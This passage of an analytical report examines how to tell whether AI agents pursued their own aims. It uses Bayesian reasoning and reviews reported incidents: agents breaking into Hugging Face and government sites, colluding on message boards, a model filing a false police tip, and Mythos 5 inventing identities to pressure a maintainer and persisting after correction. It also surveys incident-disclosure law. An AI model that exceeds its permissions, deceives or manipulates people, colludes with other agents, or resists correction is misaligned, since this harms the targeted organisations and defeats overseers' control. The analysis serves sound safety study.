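A fixed rule assigns one link to each of the five pages. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ such rules, and only one produces this path. If all the rules are equally likely, $P(b \mid R) \approx 0.00098$, so the path is about 60 times as probable for a goal-seeker as for a fixed rule. If the two kinds of program were equally likely beforehand, the program is a goal-seeker with 98% probability. If the observer knows that fixed scripts are a hundred times as common as goal-seekers on her site, that probability is 38%.

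The result also depends on which rules she thinks likely. Suppose the right link was at the top of every page. "Always take the top link" is a simple rule, so she might give it 10% of the probability she assigns across rules. Because this rule predicts the path perfectly, $P(b \mid R)$ rises to about 0.10, and the chance of a goal-seeker falls to 37% even with equal priors. She could tell the two apart by shuffling the links, since a goal-seeker would still choose the links that lead to the file, while a system following the simple rule would keep taking the top one.

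None of this reveals who supplied the goal. Divide the goal-seekers into those whose operator told them to find the file and those that came to want it by themselves. Both pick the best link 90% of the time, so both predict the path equally well:

$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid b)}{P(\text{assigned} \mid b)} = \frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{assigned})} \times \frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5} = \frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{assigned})}.$$

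However long the observer watches, the odds stay where they started.

The odds that a program has an aim of its own change only if somebody changes its assignment. Suppose the operator tells the program to fetch a different file. Suppose also that a program working on its assignment switches 95% of the time, while one with its own interest in the first file carries on 95% of the time. If the program carries on with the first file, the odds that it has an aim of its own rise 19-fold. From a starting probability of one in a thousand, that brings the probability to about 1.9%. The operator would also have to make sure the program had received the new instruction. A site owner can shuffle her links, but she can't run this test because she doesn't control the assignment.

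The calculation also covers only the goals on the observer's list. Epoch might have listed theft of its evaluation logs, theft of its passwords and damage to its site, but it would hardly have listed the assigned goal, which was to find answers to ten problems that do not exist. If applied to the traffic of 20 October, the method would probably have correctly identified goal-seekers but attributed the wrong goal to them, because looking for passwords was only a step towards the assigned one. A hand-written route-planning program with no language model could also pass the test.

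In two cases from Anthropic, an AI came closer to pursuing an aim that nobody had assigned. In one, the company told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 in July to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. No person chose the goal of sending that tip, but the model had been told to make up tasks, so the tip was a step towards something a person did want.

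In the other case, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Persisting after a correction is worse than persisting under an order never to stop. But the model was still trying to complete the objective it had been given, so it was sticking to a method rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

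### The dispute over "rogue"

Computer scientist Vishal Misra said that OpenAI's agents did what they were trained to do. He told Gulf News that they communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the Hugging Face attack negligence and rejects the idea of a super-capable AI going rogue. Other researchers told Gulf News that the word "rogue" may wrongly attribute human qualities to programs that were carrying out people's instructions.

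Qubit's Hungarian article *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) argues more fully that human design errors and over-eager programs explain what others see as a conspiracy. It says that 30% to 40% of the questions in OpenAI's test were faulty, that training had taught the models never to give up, and that they were rewarded only for capturing a "flag", a secret code that proves a successful break-in. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, likewise traces the incident to about 200 impossible tasks.

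Qubit's description doesn't quite match Misra's. If the agents were rewarded only for getting the flag, training did not reward communication itself, and they communicated because it helped them get flags. This matters because a developer can easily stop rewarding a behaviour it explicitly rewarded, but it is harder to foresee every behaviour that might help earn a reward for something else.

On the other side, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that "no one had specifically authorized those actions", and considered this crucial. In its report on the attack, quoted by TechCentral.ie, OpenAI similarly warns of agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That description is accurate, although OpenAI has some interest in it because it draws attention to its models' abilities and away from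 its sandbox. A salesman who forges signatures because his bonus depends on sales has done what the bonus rewarded. His manager may well have been negligent, but that doesn't mean the manager authorised the forgery.

Much of the dispute therefore comes from using the word "rogue" for two different findings. Misra and Guerrero-Saade have good reason to deny that the agents had aims of their own, and IST has good reason to say that they used unauthorised means. collusion.wiki's report on the German wiki, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, handles a similar word better. It says that the agents "colluded", which it defines as cooperating to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. If "rogue" were similarly defined, for example as "using means its operator did not authorise", it would fit the attack on Hugging Face and the later events at Epoch, but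 not the agents that attacked Perplexity.

The two sides disagree about what will happen next. If faulty tests and badly chosen rewards explain the incidents, the incidents should become rare once developers fix both. If capable agents tend to exceed their permission whenever that helps, incidents should continue even when the tasks are solvable and the instructions reasonable. Trajectory's experiment can't decide between these predictions, because it combined an impossible task with an order never to give up. Running the same agents on solvable problems, and on impossible ones without that order, would show how much the impossible task and the order each contributed. Mythos 5's response to correction is some evidence for the second, more worrying prediction, but it is one case from a test in which the model was supposed to attack something.

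### Degrees of confidence

Investigators of cyberattacks have long had to name culprits from incomplete records, and they have developed ways to say how sure they are. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

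Each confidence level applies to a single judgement rather than to a whole case. In January 2017 three US agencies stated with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that he had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. With AI agents, too, there is usually more confidence about who acted than about the aim.

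On that scale, Epoch's records would support high confidence that its visitors were automated and moderate confidence that language models were choosing their steps. They would support low confidence at best that nobody was steering, and no judgement about the operator's permission. Trajectory's account fills both gaps, but moderate confidence on each point seems right until an outsider has compared the transcripts with Epoch's logs. Trajectory's explanation should also lower confidence that the agents had an aim of their own.

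Stating a level for each finding also helps prevent the common error of being as confident in all six together as in each one. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is $0.9^6$, or 53%.

Among people who look for stray agents, Cable and colleagues come closest to this practice, with the "higher" and "moderate" confidence labels on their urlquery.net timeline. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, described failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. They could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, according to Associated Press, but called them consistent with activity they had already attributed to the company's agents. That wording is careful, but readers may read too much into "consistent with",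 since the attempts could be just as consistent with another company's agents.

### What developers have to disclose

The main laws on incidents with advanced AI, one European and one Californian, apply to developers, so neither would have required Trajectory Labs, as an operator, to tell Epoch anything.

The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office comes from the European Union's AI Act, which counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. The deadline starts running when the company learns that its model was involved, so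 it may never start for a developer that never examines its logs. The regulator need not publish the reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires all developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception provision comes closest to addressing whether an AI acted on its own, and only the developer's internal records could show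 that it applies.

The events at Epoch would probably fall outside both laws. Nobody was hurt, the agents reached no private data, and they did not deceive Google or, as far as anyone has reported, Trajectory.

Older rules on personal data apply regardless of the six findings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, whether a thief, a script or an agent caused it. This rule could apply to the 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked, but Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether any of the images identified real people.

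Companies set their own rules for incidents that no law covers. OpenAI says it is notifying outside organisations in stages, starting with cases where its models may have bypassed their security controls or made an online service less available, or where misalignment harmed their websites. *What Also Happened*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by late September and was publishing summaries without naming them. OpenAI largely lets those organisations decide whether to go public. Reuters reports that OpenAI expected its review to take months because its staff kept finding cases in its logs that they hadn't known about.

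The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes the institute's own failure, in which models it was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The report also describes the institute's deliberately permissive test conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, so readers can judge how far the test's design accounts for the models' behaviour.

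Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed its incident with Irregular only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Google said it had not considered the episode an example of misalignment, since the model had made a mistake and stopped. OpenAI's criteria concern telling the affected organisations rather than the public, but they would cover the same three break-ins whatever the model believed, because they are based on what happened to the website. Under Google's approach, the company that holds the only transcript also decides what the model was trying to do, and so whether to tell anyone else.
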